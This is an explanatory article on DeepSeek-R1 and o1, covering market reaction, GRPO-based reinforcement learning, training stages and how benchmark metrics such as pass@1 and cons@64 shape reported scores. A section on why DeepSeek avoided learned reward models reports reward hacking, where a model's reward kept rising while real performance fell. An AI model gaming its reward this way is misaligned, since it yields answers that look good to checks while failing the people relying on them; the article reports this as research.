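# Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and how their benchmark gains were reported in 2025

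## DeepSeek-R1 and the claims made for it

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long stretch of working before it answers a question, often with false starts and checks. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had announced o1, the best-known earlier reasoning model, four months before. DeepSeek reported that R1 matched o1 in mathematics and programming, and let anyone download R1. Press reports put the cost of developing it at under $6 million. A week after the release, shares in American technology companies fell sharply.

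A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces one token at a time, sampling each from probabilities it computes using all the text so far. Companies set prices per token and measure training data and answer length in tokens. DeepSeek's tests of R1, for example, allowed up to 32,768 tokens per answer, or several dozen pages.

The first and largest stage of training produces a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token. R1's base model is DeepSeek-V3-Base. DeepSeek's paper on R1, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), reports that the base model's training text came from web pages and e-books and included a good deal of mathematics and computer code. A base model holds a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use. Given an exam question, it may write another question instead of an answer, because questions follow one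 another in exam papers.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. In supervised fine-tuning, the data are pairs of a prompt and a good response, and the model learns to imitate the responses. Developers usually follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own responses, each response gets a score, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For ordinary conversation, the scores often come from a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer. These steps produce a chat model, which follows instructions and answers directly. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, and DeepSeek-V3 are both chat models.

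Chain-of-thought prompting is an older way to get a chat model to show its working. In 2022 researchers found that models did much better on complex problems if the prompt contained a few worked examples, or just the words "Let's think step by step". The model then writes intermediate steps and can build on each one when it computes the next, as people do with long multiplication on paper. This needs no retraining. Developers train reasoning models, by contrast, to write a long chain of thought without such a prompt.

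### From o1 to the Nature paper

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) compared it with GPT-4o on the AIME, a mathematics examination for strong American high-school students. GPT-4o solved 12% of the 2024 problems on average and o1 solved 74%. The version released that day, o1-preview, scored 44.6%. OpenAI attributed the improvement to reinforcement learning on the chain of thought, but it did not publish the details of its training method. It also hid the raw chains of thought from users and showed them a summary instead.

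The full o1 reached ChatGPT subscribers on 5 December 2024 (VentureBeat, *OpenAI launches full o1 model with 34% reduced error rate*, 2024). That day OpenAI also began selling a $200 monthly subscription with a mode of o1 that uses more computation per answer. Two weeks later it offered outside developers a newly trained version, o1-2024-12-17. OpenAI (2024) reported that this version scored 79.2% on AIME, and DeepSeek later chose it as the model to compare R1 against.

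Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in July 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded. On 26 December 2024 the company released DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token (DeepSeek, 2024). This design, called a mixture of experts, saves computation by sending each token through only a few of the network's many parts. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens and then applied supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

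R1 followed less than four weeks later. DeepSeek published R1's weights (the values of all its parameters) under the MIT licence, which lets anyone run, alter and sell the model. It did not publish the training data. On the same day, DeepSeek released six smaller models it had made by distillation, which meant training other base models on R1's outputs.

The stock market reacted on Monday 27 January, by which time DeepSeek's free app led the download chart in Apple's App Store. *Tech stocks tank as Chinese AI competitor makes its debut* (Choe, 2025) reported that Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, closed down 16.9% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index closed down 3.1%. Nvidia lost roughly $600 billion in market value, more than double the previous one-day record for any company on Wall Street, which was also Nvidia's (Reuters, 2025). Most American shares nevertheless rose that day. The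 heavy losses were among companies whose value depended on AI spending, including Constellation Energy, a power company with plans to supply data centres, which lost a fifth of its value.

Investors sold because they feared that a competitive model might need far fewer chips than they had assumed. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, repeated DeepSeek's claim of two months' work for under $6 million, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the episode "AI's Sputnik moment". Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, disagreed, arguing that a competitive chatbot was a much smaller thing than the infrastructure the American companies were building. Brian Jacobsen of Annex Wealth Management thought the news might be overstated. The size of the fall is good evidence of how seriously investors took the cost claim in January 2025, but not of whether the claim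 was right.

On 17 September 2025, the journal Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. Elizabeth Gibney reported in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Scientific American's reprint of a Nature news story, that R1 was thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review. By then, users had downloaded the model 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models.

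Newer models have since replaced both R1 and o1. DeepSeek described its V3.2 models of December 2025 as "Reasoning-first models built for agents" (DeepSeek, 2025). Agents are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. In September 2026, DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash and claimed that it beat Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on some tests (China Economic Review, *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model*, 2026).

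### The tests

Most of the argument about R1 concerns six benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with an agreed way of marking them.

| Test | Task | Marking |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 competition problems for strong high-school students, each with a whole number as its answer | A program compares the final number with the official answer |
| MATH-500 | 500 mathematics problems in five levels of difficulty | The same, with software that recognises equivalent expressions |
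| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | A program reads off the chosen letter |
| Codeforces | Problems from contests on a competitive programming website | Test cases check the code; the results convert to a rating on the scale for human contestants |
| LiveCodeBench | Recent contest-style programming problems; DeepSeek used those from August 2024 to January 2025 | Test cases check the code |
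| SWE-bench Verified | Real faults in open-source software, which the model has to repair | The project's own tests must pass after the repair |

One of the AIME problems that Guo and colleagues reproduce illustrates the difficulty. It calls a whole number "*b*-eautiful" if it has exactly two digits when written in base *b* and those digits add up to its square root. For example, 81 is 13-eautiful because 81 = 6 × 13 + 3 and 6 + 3 = 9. The problem asks for the smallest base with more than ten such numbers. If the digits are *a* and *c* and their sum is *s*, then *s*² = *ab* + *c*, so *s*(*s* − 1) = *a*(*b* − 1). We therefore need to count the values of *s* for which *s*(*s* − 1) is divisible by *b* − 1. That count exceeds ten only when *b* − 1 has at least four different prime factors. The smallest such number is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, so the answer is 211. A model that writes 211 in the required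 box gets full credit, whether it found this argument, tried bases one after another, or guessed.

The sample question from GPQA is shorter and depends more on knowledge. One quantum state lasts a billionth of a second and another a hundred-millionth, and the model must pick an energy gap large enough to tell them apart clearly. States this short-lived have uncertain energies. For the shorter-lived state the uncertainty is a little under a millionth of an electronvolt, and only one of the four options, a ten-thousandth of an electronvolt, is larger than that. A blind guess is right a quarter of the time on this question but almost never on the AIME.

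MATH-500 is easier than the AIME, and by September 2024 OpenAI considered the MATH problems too easy to tell the best models apart. The programming tests Codeforces and LiveCodeBench use self-contained puzzles, while SWE-bench Verified requires changes to a large existing program, which is closer to what professional programmers do.

Comparisons with people need some care. OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer the GPQA Diamond questions and found that o1 outscored them. DeepSeek compared R1 with people of PhD level who could search the web and found that the people scored higher. R1's somewhat lower score than o1's contributed to this difference, but so did the choice of experts. OpenAI added that its result did not make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all respects".

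All six tests score only the final output, using a rule that a computer can apply. DeepSeek used the same sort of rule in training. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* describes the reward as 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise, on mathematics and programming problems. The benchmarks therefore test R1 on work very similar to its training problems, and good scores are weaker evidence of how well it performs tasks where no rule can check the answer.

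### Three claims

The claim that most interested researchers was that reinforcement learning alone can produce reasoning. It concerns a related model, R1-Zero, more than R1. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from the base model without supervised fine-tuning, rewarding it for correct answers in a set format. During this training, its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its chains of thought grew longer though it had no human examples to copy. For R1, DeepSeek added thousands of samples of readable working, and later more fine-tuning, partly because R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its chains of thought.

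It is less clear how much of the improvement can be attributed to reinforcement learning alone. The base model's training text already included large amounts of written-out reasoning, and Guo and colleagues themselves concluded that such models "inherently possess substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks". On that reading, reinforcement learning draws out an ability that was mostly there already. A stronger reading is that it creates a new ability, and a rise in the AIME score is consistent with either interpretation.

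DeepSeek's (2025) release note for R1 opened with the claim "Performance on par with OpenAI-o1", without limiting it to any subject, and this is the version most people heard. Further down, the note restricted the claim to "Math, code, and reasoning tasks". The claim in the R1 paper is narrower still. It reports that R1 was level with o1-2024-12-17 in mathematics, scoring 79.8% on AIME to o1's 79.2%, with similar results in contest programming, but that o1 was ahead on Aider, a test of code editing.

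DeepSeek was also said to have built R1 cheaply. The figure of under $6 million was for the base model, V3, although it circulated as the cost of the model that had matched o1. The Nature version put the additional training for R1 at $294,000. The costs of rival models are even less certain. McKenna put DeepSeek's spending at 3% to 5% of what o1 had reportedly cost, which implies roughly $120 million to $200 million for o1, whereas Scientific American wrote that rival models were thought to have cost tens of millions.

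"Cheap" could also refer to the price of using R1, which is separate from the cost of training it. At launch, DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, about twice its standard rate for V3. R1 also usually needs many more tokens to answer the same question because it writes out its working.

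## How reasoning models are trained

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before its answer. A chat model without this training will also show its working if the prompt asks for it, but what it writes is usually short and goes straight from the question to an answer. Chain-of-thought prompting can hurt R1's performance. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* that worked examples in the prompt, which had helped earlier models, consistently made R1 perform worse, and it advises users simply to describe the problem.

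Another way to improve a chat model's results is to ask it the same question many times and submit the most common answer. This majority vote uses a lot of computation, as a reasoning model does, but the attempts are independent, so none can correct a mistake in another. If a model gets a problem right 30% of the time and its wrong answers vary widely, a vote among many attempts will nearly always find the right answer. But if it gets the problem right 10% of the time and makes one particular mistake 40% of the time, the vote will nearly always return that mistake. On AIME 2024, a vote among 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, according to the appendix to OpenAI's o1 announcement, although the announcement's main text gives GPT-4o's score as 12%.

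### One step of R1-Zero's training

DeepSeek put every training question into a fixed template to get the base model, V3-Base, to answer. The template briefly described a conversation in which an assistant first thinks and then answers, with markers around the thinking and around the answer. It gave no advice on how to solve problems. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models mathematics questions without a template, and V3-Base was the least likely to answer rather than just continue the text. It answered more often with DeepSeek's template.

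All the questions had answers that a program could check. DeepSeek's collection held about 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it had no reliable way to mark them.

In each training step, R1-Zero generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Each answer was scored 1 or 0 for its final result, and a second reward, with equal weight, depended on whether the thinking was between the right markers. Training then adjusted the model's parameters. DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers.

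The algorithm that turns the rewards into adjustments is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each answer it computes an *advantage*, which measures how well that answer did compared with the other 15 answers to the same question:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are correct and that all 16 have the right format, so the format reward is the same for each and cancels out. The mean reward is then 4/16 = 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards typically lie from their mean, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and the tokens of the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these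 advantages.

Rare successes have the largest effect. If only one answer in 16 is correct, its advantage is +3.87, and each wrong answer gets −0.26. If all 16 are correct or all 16 wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that question. Some later developers discard such groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for example, describes a method that keeps a group only if it contains at least one correct and one incorrect answer.

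Reinforcement learning can improve a model on a question only if the base model already solves it occasionally. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt will produce at least one correct answer in only about 15% of groups of 16 attempts. DeepSeek's early experiments fit this pattern. It first tried the method on a model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion. Neither made meaningful progress on the AIME, and their answers became repetitive as they got longer. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. However, it later got an improvement from a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, so size is not the whole explanation.

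Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so the update reinforces a pointless detour in a correct solution and discourages the good steps in a wrong one. This is crude, but the errors tend to average out over millions of answers, and steps that appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones become more common. The reward does not directly score checking or backtracking, but if answers that contain a check are right more often, the model will learn to write more checks.

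### Where GRPO came from, and its side effects

In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek introduced GRPO, a version of the established Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) algorithm that requires fewer computing resources. PPO also compares each reward with an expected reward, but it gets the expected reward from a second network, the value model, which is usually about as large as the language model itself. The value model has to predict from a partial answer whether the finished answer will be correct, which is especially hard for a long chain of thought because the language model may later reverse what it has just written. GRPO has no value model and uses the group's average reward as the expected reward.

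A drawback of GRPO is that it needs many answers to each question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers often run it with far more samples per prompt than PPO, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on the others in its group. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers, each at most 1,024 tokens long. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek used smaller groups but allowed much longer answers.

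GRPO's main advantages over PPO seem to be that it needs fewer computing resources and is easier to use. In DeepSeek's comparison on MATH problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with a common default setting, but came close once DeepSeek tuned that setting.

The full formula has two more parts, which keep the updates stable. DeepSeek generated answers in batches of 8,192 and used each batch for 16 updates, so by the later updates the model had changed slightly since generating the answers. GRPO corrects for this by multiplying the advantage by the ratio of the answer's probability under the current model to its probability under the older one. It also limits the effect of this ratio so that a single batch cannot change the model too much. The second part is a small penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the current model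 every 400 steps, which allowed R1-Zero to end up very different from the model it started as.

Liu and colleagues found two biases in GRPO. The first, a length bias, arises because the formula in *DeepSeekMath* averages each answer's update over its tokens. A wrong answer of 10,000 tokens therefore receives a tenth of the penalty per token that a 1,000-token one does, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. This could make answers grow during training even if the extra length didn't improve accuracy.

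The other bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. In a group with one correct answer out of 16, the absolute values of the advantages add up to 48% of the total for an evenly split group. Without the division, they would add up to 23%. Liu and colleagues trained models with both the averaging and the division removed. They found that wrong answers no longer grew steadily longer, while accuracy held up.

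It is uncertain how much the length bias affected R1-Zero. The formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* applies to each answer as a whole, without averaging over tokens, so DeepSeek's program may have differed from the earlier version. Developers can fix these faults, which *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) attributes to GRPO's particular ways of normalising and averaging, not to checkable rewards in general. It adds that the correction by Liu and colleagues makes the updates noisier.

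### Why DeepSeek avoided learned reward models

*DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model, as developers often do for chat models. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek used only rules to assign rewards, mainly because of *reward hacking*, in which a model finds answers that score well without being good. A learned reward model overrates some answers, and over thousands of steps, reinforcement learning tends to make the model produce more of them. Developers can retrain the reward model as this happens, but that takes more computation and complicates the process.

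DeepSeek observed the problem when it trained with a reward model for helpfulness. The reward kept going up while the model's performance on Codeforces went down. The last stage of R1's training did need such rewards, but DeepSeek used them for only the final 400 of its 1,700 steps.

DeepSeek also tried reward models that score each step of a solution, which could in principle distinguish correct steps from mistakes. But it was hard to define a step, and harder to judge whether one was correct, because automatic judgements were unreliable and human ones were too slow to collect in bulk. The reward models were also open to reward hacking.

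DeepSeek also tried a search technique from AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, to explore many possible continuations of a partial solution. There are far more ways to continue a text than moves in a board game, and DeepSeek could not train a good enough model to guide the search. It added that its failures do not prove either approach unworkable.

Rule-based rewards are harder to exploit, but they depend only on the final answer. The science questions had between four and eight options each, so a blind guess had at least a one-in-eight chance of earning the full reward. When a guess is correct, the training update reinforces whatever reasoning came before it.

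Some grading methods fall between a strict rule and a learned judge of quality. When DeepSeek later collected fine-tuning data for R1, it had DeepSeek-V3 compare some of the answers with a reference answer. DeepSeek found this kind of comparison robust against reward hacking as long as the answers were short and well defined.

### What changed as R1-Zero trained

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose gradually from 15.6% to 77.9% over the 10,400 training steps. It soon solved 90% to 95% of the MATH problems in the three easiest levels and stayed there, so its later gains on MATH came from harder problems. On the hardest level, its accuracy rose from about 55% to about 90%.

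The model's answers to the training questions also grew longer, from hundreds of tokens to thousands. DeepSeek described the growth as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation", meaning that nobody had told the model to write more. The reward did not favor longer answers, but DeepSeek did raise the limit on their length during training. It cut off answers at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and at 65,536 after that. Answer length and performance both jumped when the limit changed, and DeepSeek attributes the jump to the new limit, so some of the final score depended on that setting.

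DeepSeek also counted ten words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check". Their total count rose five- to sevenfold during training. The list also includes "but" and "however", and longer answers contain more of any common word, so the increase is weaker evidence of reflection than it seems. R1-Zero hardly used "wait" early on, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and used it much more after step 8,000. The last increase came at about the same time as the higher token limit, so the two may be connected.

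The best-known example is what DeepSeek called the "aha moment". An intermediate version of R1-Zero was solving the equation √(*a* − √(*a* + *x*)) = *x*. After squaring both sides twice and getting an equation containing *x*⁴, it wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then went back to the original equation and began again, step by step.

DeepSeek presented this as a sign that the model had learned to rethink its approach. However, Liu and colleagues found similar phrases in the output of V3-Base before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero reflected more often than the base model, but its answers that included reflection were not necessarily more accurate. Reflection may still be useful, since a model may reflect most on the problems that are hardest for it.

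### The four stages of R1

R1-Zero mixed languages, wrote reasoning that was hard to read, and often ignored instructions about answer format. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 separately in four stages, again starting from V3-Base.

**Cold start.** DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. To get them, it had R1-Zero answer thousands of questions and kept the answers that were correct and legible. Human annotators rewrote some of these in a more conversational style, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. The new style was in the first person, so R1 tends to write "I" where R1-Zero wrote "we" or used no pronoun. DeepSeek chose this style because users liked it, but warned that the lively tone could lead people to trust the model too much. It said the tone reflects its own engineering more than any human-like intelligence.

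The first reinforcement learning stage used nearly the same method as R1-Zero's training. DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but slightly lowered coding scores.

**Fine-tuning on 800,000 samples.** DeepSeek used the model from the previous stage to answer a large set of reasoning questions several times each, and kept about 600,000 correct and readable answers. It added about 200,000 samples of writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. The mathematics samples averaged about 6,100 tokens and the general ones about 1,400. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) points out that this fine-tuning started again from V3-Base. DeepSeek discarded the parameters trained in the earlier stages and kept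 only the text they had helped to produce.

**Second reinforcement learning.** The last stage combined rule-based rewards for reasoning questions with learned reward models for helpfulness and safety.

DeepSeek tested the model after each stage. The scores in the table are percentages, except for Codeforces, which uses a rating. CNMO is a Chinese high-school mathematics olympiad, IF-Eval measures how well a model follows explicit instructions, and ArenaHard uses another language model to judge responses to open-ended requests.

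| Test | R1-Zero | After cold start | After first reinforcement learning | After 800,000 samples | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 43.2 | 39.6 | 44.6 | 45.6 | 49.2 |
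| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| ArenaHard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The AIME score of 77.9% belongs to R1-Zero, while the lower score of 59.0% belongs to a different model, V3-Base after cold-start fine-tuning on a few thousand examples. DeepSeek attributes the lower score to the small number of examples, but the natural comparison is with 15.6%, the score at which R1-Zero's training began. On that comparison, imitating a few thousand good solutions achieved about 70% of the improvement that R1-Zero made in 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning. That reinforcement learning produced the solutions, so the result does not make it unnecessary, but it does suggest that a base model can learn much of the skill quickly once long, correct chains of thought are available.

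The first reinforcement learning stage then raised the AIME score by 15 points and the Codeforces rating by about 150. Later changes in the AIME score were small, given that each of the test's 30 problems is worth 3.3 points.

R1-Zero still scored more than nine points higher than R1 on CNMO and four points higher on GPQA Diamond. In making the answers readable, DeepSeek lost some of the model's ability in these subjects, or at least did not recover all of it. R1 was much better at programming and, above all, at following instructions.

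Most of the gain in the final stage was on open-ended requests, with the ArenaHard score rising from 75.6% to 92.3%. DeepSeek had trained its helpfulness reward model on judgements that DeepSeek-V3 gave when prompted in ArenaHard's format. The test used a different model as judge, but training and test still rewarded similar things, so the rise probably overstates how much R1 improved for users in general. DeepSeek described the final stage's gains in code and mathematics as marginal, which fits most of the figures, but the Codeforces rating rose by 283 points.

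### Test-time compute

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering. A model uses roughly the same amount of computation for each token it writes, so the number of tokens is a fair measure of test-time compute for a single model. Developers can increase test-time compute by having the model write a longer chain of thought or make more attempts.

When OpenAI announced o1, it published two graphs of the model's accuracy on the AIME, one against the computation used for reinforcement learning and the other against test-time compute. Accuracy rose fairly smoothly in both. The horizontal axes were logarithmic, so a steady rise means that each doubling of computation adds about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling added 5 points, a gain of 20 points would need four doublings, or 16 times the computation. The gains are therefore dependable, but each further point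 takes more computation than the last, and the gains must level off at some point because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

A reasoning model's score on a test depends on how long the model is allowed to work. OpenAI ran o1 at its highest test-time compute setting for the published results, unless it stated otherwise.

DeepSeek measured how many tokens R1 used on 366 problems from 93 mathematics competitions held in 2024. R1 solved 61.8% of them, writing an average of 8,793 thinking tokens per problem. GPT-4o solved 24.7%, writing an average of 711 tokens per problem.

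Giving GPT-4o 16 attempts per problem did not let it catch up with R1. It generated more tokens in total than R1, but taking a majority vote among its answers barely improved its score. R1 benefited from its tokens because it used them in one continuous chain of reasoning, where later steps could build on or correct earlier ones.

Comparing R1 with GPT-4o does not isolate the effect of reasoning training, because the two models come from different companies and have different base models. DeepSeek-V3 is a closer match for R1 because both started from V3-Base. On AIME 2024, V3 scored 39.2% and R1 scored 79.8%, so a chat model with the same base achieved about half of R1's score.

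R1 used more thinking tokens on harder problems. It used fewer than 100 on a sum like 1 + 1, fewer than 7,000 on the easier competition problems, and more than 18,000 on the hardest. R1 learned to do this during training, without DeepSeek programming it, although DeepSeek admits that R1 still overthinks some simple questions.

Across different problems, R1's success rate is lowest where its answers are longest, because hard problems cause both. DeepSeek's graph therefore cannot show how much R1's success rate would fall if it had to stop sooner on the same problem. OpenAI's second graph is better evidence for that, since it plots one model's results on one test as the amount of computation changes.

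### Borderline cases

DeepSeek-V3 is a chat model by the definition at the start of this section, and DeepSeek also classed it as "non-o1-like". But it was unusually good at mathematics for a chat model. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, V3 scored 16 points higher on AIME than the next best chat model in DeepSeek's comparison, which scored 23.3%. V3 also beat o1-preview, a reasoning model, on MATH-500.

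DeepSeek used an internal R1 model, an earlier relative of the one it released, to help produce V3's fine-tuning data for mathematics, programming and logic. The internal model's answers were accurate, but DeepSeek reported that they were overthought, poorly formatted and too long. It therefore trained intermediate "expert" models on a mixture of ordinary answers and R1's answers, pairing the latter with instructions to reflect and verify. After reinforcement learning, the expert models wrote shorter answers that kept some features of R1's, and DeepSeek used the best of these answers to fine-tune V3.

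DeepSeek measured the effect of this method on an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5. Training on the experts' answers instead of ordinary short ones raised its MATH-500 score from 74.6% to 83.2%, but nearly doubled the average answer length, from 769 to 1,510 tokens. On LiveCodeBench, the score rose from 31.1% to 37.4% with answers only 9% longer. DeepSeek then chose settings for V3 that balanced accuracy against length.

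V3 also went through reinforcement learning with GRPO, partly with rule-based rewards. It differs from R1 in the length of working that DeepSeek trained it to produce, not in the algorithm, the kind of reward or the source of its training data. DeepSeek tested V3 with a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer, which is fewer than R1 used on average on the 2024 competition problems.

V3 is still a chat model, but it is an imperfect baseline for R1 because it had already received some reasoning training indirectly. Subtracting V3's score from R1's therefore underestimates what reasoning training adds.

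DeepSeek made the six distilled models by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's 800,000 samples, without reinforcement learning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) treats distillation as a separate route to the same kind of model, one that passes on the outputs of reinforcement learning without repeating the process. The distilled models write long chains of thought without being prompted to, and the one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. Since they learned by imitation to do what R1 does, it would be odd to call R1 a reasoning model but not them. DeepSeek had also only fine-tuned R1 itself by the end of its cold start. Developers first obtained this behaviour through reinforcement learning, but the definition of a reasoning model does not require it.

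Later models also blur the boundary by letting users switch the long chain of thought on or off. Examples released in 2025 include Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek's own V3.1. DeepSeek had taken a small step in this direction with R1 by including training responses without a chain of thought for greetings such as "hello". By the definition, a switchable model is a reasoning model, since its developers trained it to reason at length. With the switch off, however, it answers as a chat model does, and its scores belong with those of chat models. Tables of scores for these models therefore have to state the mode and token limit as well as the model's name.

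## What a benchmark score counts

A reasoning model picks its tokens partly at random, so two attempts at the same problem can end in different answers. A tester who runs each problem many times has to combine the right and wrong answers into one percentage. Developers did this in several ways in 2025, and for some models the choice of method changed the score on the same test by more than 20 points.

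### Four measures

The simplest measure, *pass@1*, is the average chance that a single attempt is correct. If a tester runs *k* attempts at a problem, the estimate for that problem is

pass@1 = number of correct attempts ÷ *k*

and the score for the test is the average over its problems. Extra attempts make this estimate steadier, but they do not tend to raise it.

Testers usually call the score for a majority vote among *k* attempts *cons@k*, short for consensus:

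cons@*k* = 1 if the most common of the *k* answers is correct, otherwise 0

*pass@k* counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is correct. Testers often run more than *k* attempts, because a single batch of *k* gives a noisy result. If *n* attempts produced *c* correct answers, then

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the chance that a batch of *k* attempts, drawn at random from the *n*, contains only wrong ones. With *k* = 1 the formula reduces to *c*/*n*, which is pass@1 again.

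In *best-of-n*, a selection rule rates each of *n* attempts without knowing the correct answer, and the tester submits the one with the highest rating:

best-of-*n* = 1 if the highest-rated attempt is correct, otherwise 0

The rule is often a second model trained to predict whether an answer is right.

Suppose a test has four problems and a model makes eight attempts at each.

| Problem | Correct attempts | Wrong attempts | pass@1 | cons@8 | pass@8 |
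|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 3 | 5, all with different answers | 37.5% | 100% | 100% |
| C | 2 | 6, five of them with the same answer | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| D | 0 | 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Whole test | 11 | 21 | 34.4% | 50% | 75% |

The same 32 answers give a score of 34.4%, 50% or 75%, depending on the metric. With a smaller *k*, pass@*k* falls between 34.4% and 75%. For problem C, pass@2 is 1 − C(6, 2)/C(8, 2) = 1 − 15/28, or about 46%, and for the whole test it is 51.8%.

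The best-of-8 score depends on the selection rule. A rule that chose at random would average 34.4%, the same as pass@1. Voting gets problem C wrong, where a random choice would be correct one time in four. A rule that chose a correct attempt on A and C but a wrong one on B would score 50%. A perfect rule would score 75%, the same as pass@8, because problem D has no correct attempt to choose.

### Why DeepSeek averaged 64 attempts

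DeepSeek reported a pass@1 score of 79.8% for R1 on AIME 2024. The score is the share of correct answers across 1,920 attempts, 64 for each of 30 problems. *DeepSeek-R1* calls the procedure "pass@k evaluation" and uses *k* for the number of attempts it averages, so a reader could easily mistake 79.8% for the share of problems R1 solved at least once in 64 attempts.

Greedy decoding takes less compute. The model always picks the most likely next token, so in principle it gives the same answer every time. DeepSeek tried this on reasoning models and found that they repeated themselves more and that scores varied a lot between checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training. Repetition is a particular risk in long answers. Once a model has written the same passage twice, it becomes more likely to write it a third time, and greedy decoding has no random choice that might break the loop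 before the token limit. Scores vary between checkpoints because a tiny change in the parameters can alter one early token and, as a result, thousands of later ones. With only one answer per problem, this effect isn't averaged out.

DeepSeek instead sampled at a temperature of 0.6. Temperature controls how random the choice of token is. At 1, the model samples from the probabilities as it computed them, and as the temperature approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding. A temperature of 0.6 raises each probability to the power 1/0.6 and rescales the results to add up to 100%, so two tokens at 80% and 20% become roughly 91% and 9%. DeepSeek also sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability.

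It used 64 attempts for GPQA Diamond as well, 16 for MATH-500 and Codeforces, and 8 for LiveCodeBench. Averaging the attempts reduces the random variation between runs but does not remove it.

### One model, several scores

DeepSeek and OpenAI both published more than one kind of score for AIME 2024. The last three rows are distilled models.

| Model | pass@1 | cons@64 | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
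| R1 | 79.8% | 86.7% | 90.0% (pass@64) |
| o1, as announced in September 2024 | 74% | 83% | 93% (best of 1,000) |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5% | 83.3% | |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 83.3% | |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70.0% | 86.7% | |

On a 30-problem test, the vote's score of 86.7% corresponds to 26 problems, and 90.0% corresponds to 27. R1 therefore failed on three problems in all 64 attempts, and no rule for selecting among its answers could have solved more than one problem beyond what the vote did. On the 27 problems R1 solved at least once, its average success rate was about 89%. Most of the gain from voting came from problems that R1 usually got right.

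*DeepSeek-R1* reports a score of 86.7% for two different models. One is R1-Zero, which rose from 77.9% at pass@1 to 86.7% by majority vote. That vote was probably among 16 attempts rather than 64, because DeepSeek's graph of R1-Zero's progress plots cons@16.

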